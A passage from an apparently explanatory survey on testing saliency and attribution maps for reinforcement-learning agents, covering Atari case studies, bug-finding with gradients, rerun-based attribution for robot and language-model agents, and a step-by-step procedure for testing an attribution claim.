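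The maps correctly indicated that the displayed score affected the agent, since changing it affected the agent's rewards. But the strength of the highlight didn't predict how much a given change would lower those rewards, a failure that can occur with attributions in general.

**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between distance and salience over 1,000 ordinary frames, then moved the enemies themselves. The hypothesis predicts clearly negative numbers throughout:

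| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, ordinary play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, the perturbation maps show a weak correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies, so the paper's conclusion that there is no substantial correlation even in ordinary play is too strong for these maps. But the correlation nearly disappears when the researchers move the enemies, except perhaps for the first one. Something else that varies with distance during play, such as the enemy's position in the maze, probably explains most of the correlation.

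The numbers in these case studies can't replace a test of IG, which might have produced different maps. Even so, a high IG score for the tunnel's pixels wouldn't establish that the agent aims at tunnels, just as a bright patch on an object map doesn't. The survey's finding about untested claims concerns researchers' habits, which better axioms wouldn't change.

### Faults that maps helped to find

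The three claims in the survey that had further support all identified real weaknesses in the agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorized positions. Its developers placed an extra pellet next to a familiar route, and the agent ignored it. When they inverted the enemy formation in Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In Seaquest, a submarine game, visualizations suggested that an agent hadn't learned that it had to surface for air, and further runs confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death.

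Saliency maps have also revealed programming errors. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, built an agent whose network had one branch for the value of the state and another for the advantage of each action. The agent scored more than 3,000 points, so they had no reason to suspect a fault. Guided backpropagation then showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value branch, and they found a wrongly connected layer and a mistake where the two branches merged. In another network, the gradients were zero at the input, which led them to a type of layer that wasn't learning. After they replaced that type of layer, the agent started to learn in the higher layers.

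These successes are useful, and the developers could check them by inspecting the code, but the maps only had to distinguish a working branch from a broken one, not rank pixels correctly. Rosynski and colleagues go further and conclude, on weaker evidence, that the edge-detector criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't seem to apply to agents. They judged the maps by eye, gave no fidelity scores and didn't run the randomization test, although they observed that maps looked different for well-trained and poorly trained agents. They also found no sign that the methods designed to explain a particular action highlighted the objects that determined it, though they didn't test IG.

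Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected maps to behaviour more systematically. They added up the scores of all the pixels in each object and tracked each object's share of the total, which they call attention, during training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the attention for agents trained with the DQN or QR-DQN algorithms, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO.

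If the shares reflect what the agents rely on, recolouring the bricks should hurt the first group more, and it did. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above, which had no measurable effect on any agent. The ordinary game scores did not show these differences.

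They also built a known cause into the agents' training, which Huber and colleagues had considered hard to do because agents have no dataset to manipulate. They trained agents on custom versions of Pong with two balls, varying which ball earned a reward and how. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one ball. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attention, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this preference. Agents trained with an unrewarded second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it, so the maps had revealed an unintended habit.

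A third study, of simulated people pressing buttons, is less conclusive. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied heavily on the sense of their own joints and muscles, and the researchers suspected that they had memorized the buttons' positions. A second group, trained with moving buttons, relied more on seeing the buttons. Moving the buttons for the first group would have tested the suspicion more directly than comparing two groups of agents.

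Beylier and colleagues made their main maps with the LRP rule that can credit unused inputs. They reduced this concern by repeating the main Atari and Pong findings with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps. They didn't use IG, so the study is stronger evidence for the procedure than for IG's accuracy.

### Rerunning robots and language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 compute attributions by rerunning the agent with altered inputs. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a robot policy that receives camera images, the robot's joint state and a written instruction. They divided a successful run into phases and replaced one kind of input during a phase, for example with an average image. The robot then continued from the state its altered actions had led to. They used 128 random orders to estimate a Shapley value for each combination of phase and input, with task success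 as the output.

In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases. The method also identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than measuring how much the next action changed. The robot sometimes still completed the task without returning to its original trajectory, so a large change in movement doesn't always mean failure.

For language-model agents, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a run and repeatedly reruns the agent from there. Because such agents choose partly at random, the outcomes can differ even if nobody changes anything. The method therefore also redraws the step from the unchanged policy to measure this variation. The paper tests the method on artificial examples with known causes.

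Reruns can also test scores from a method that needs less computation. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to predict the effect of shortening each tool output an agent has received, then compares the predictions with reruns from saved states. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the rerun results and got the direction right 84% of the time. *FlyHack* (2026) makes a similar comparison for IG, in a model of a fly's visual system rather than an agent. IG's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the true effects when both its baseline and the intervention set connections to zero. IG ranked the important connections highly under every baseline in the study, but the sizes of its scores were meaningful only when the intervention matched the baseline.

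The choice of intervention matters for text too. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reuse records of past tasks. One of these systems stored only short summaries of lessons. Removing the summaries lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing their content with irrelevant text or meaningless characters made little difference. Someone who only removed the summaries might have concluded that the agent was following the advice in them.

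### A procedure for testing a claim

Suppose IG gives a high score to the key that an agent carries, and someone concludes that the agent tries the door because it has the key. A sound test would go as follows:

1. **Write down a prediction that could fail.** For example, the agent will try the door in at least 90% of runs with the key and at most 10% without it.
2. **Change the state of the game.** Take the key away in the simulator just before the agent reaches the door. Painting over its pixels could create a screen the agent has never seen.
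3. **Add controls.** Change something of similar size that has a low score, such as the colour of a wall tile, and also rerun the agent with no change at all.
4. **Run every condition from the same saved states.** Use matching random seeds where possible, and include states that played no part in forming the claim.
5. **Record the action and the return separately.** Then compare the effects with the prediction and with the scores.

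The last step matters because the door stays locked without the key, so removing the key reduces any agent's return to 0. An agent that tries every door would lose as much reward as one that checks for the key first, and only the action at the door distinguishes them.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A handful of runs is enough to detect a fall in an outcome's frequency from 90% to 10%. For a fall from 50% to 40%, an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level takes nearly 400 independent runs in each condition. Matching the random seeds across conditions can reduce that number.

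If the agent still tries the door without the key, the original claim is false, but the key may still matter. The agent might also remember picking up the key, and either the key or the memory could be enough to make it try the door. To test this, the researcher would have to remove the key and the memory separately and together, as with any inputs that might interact.
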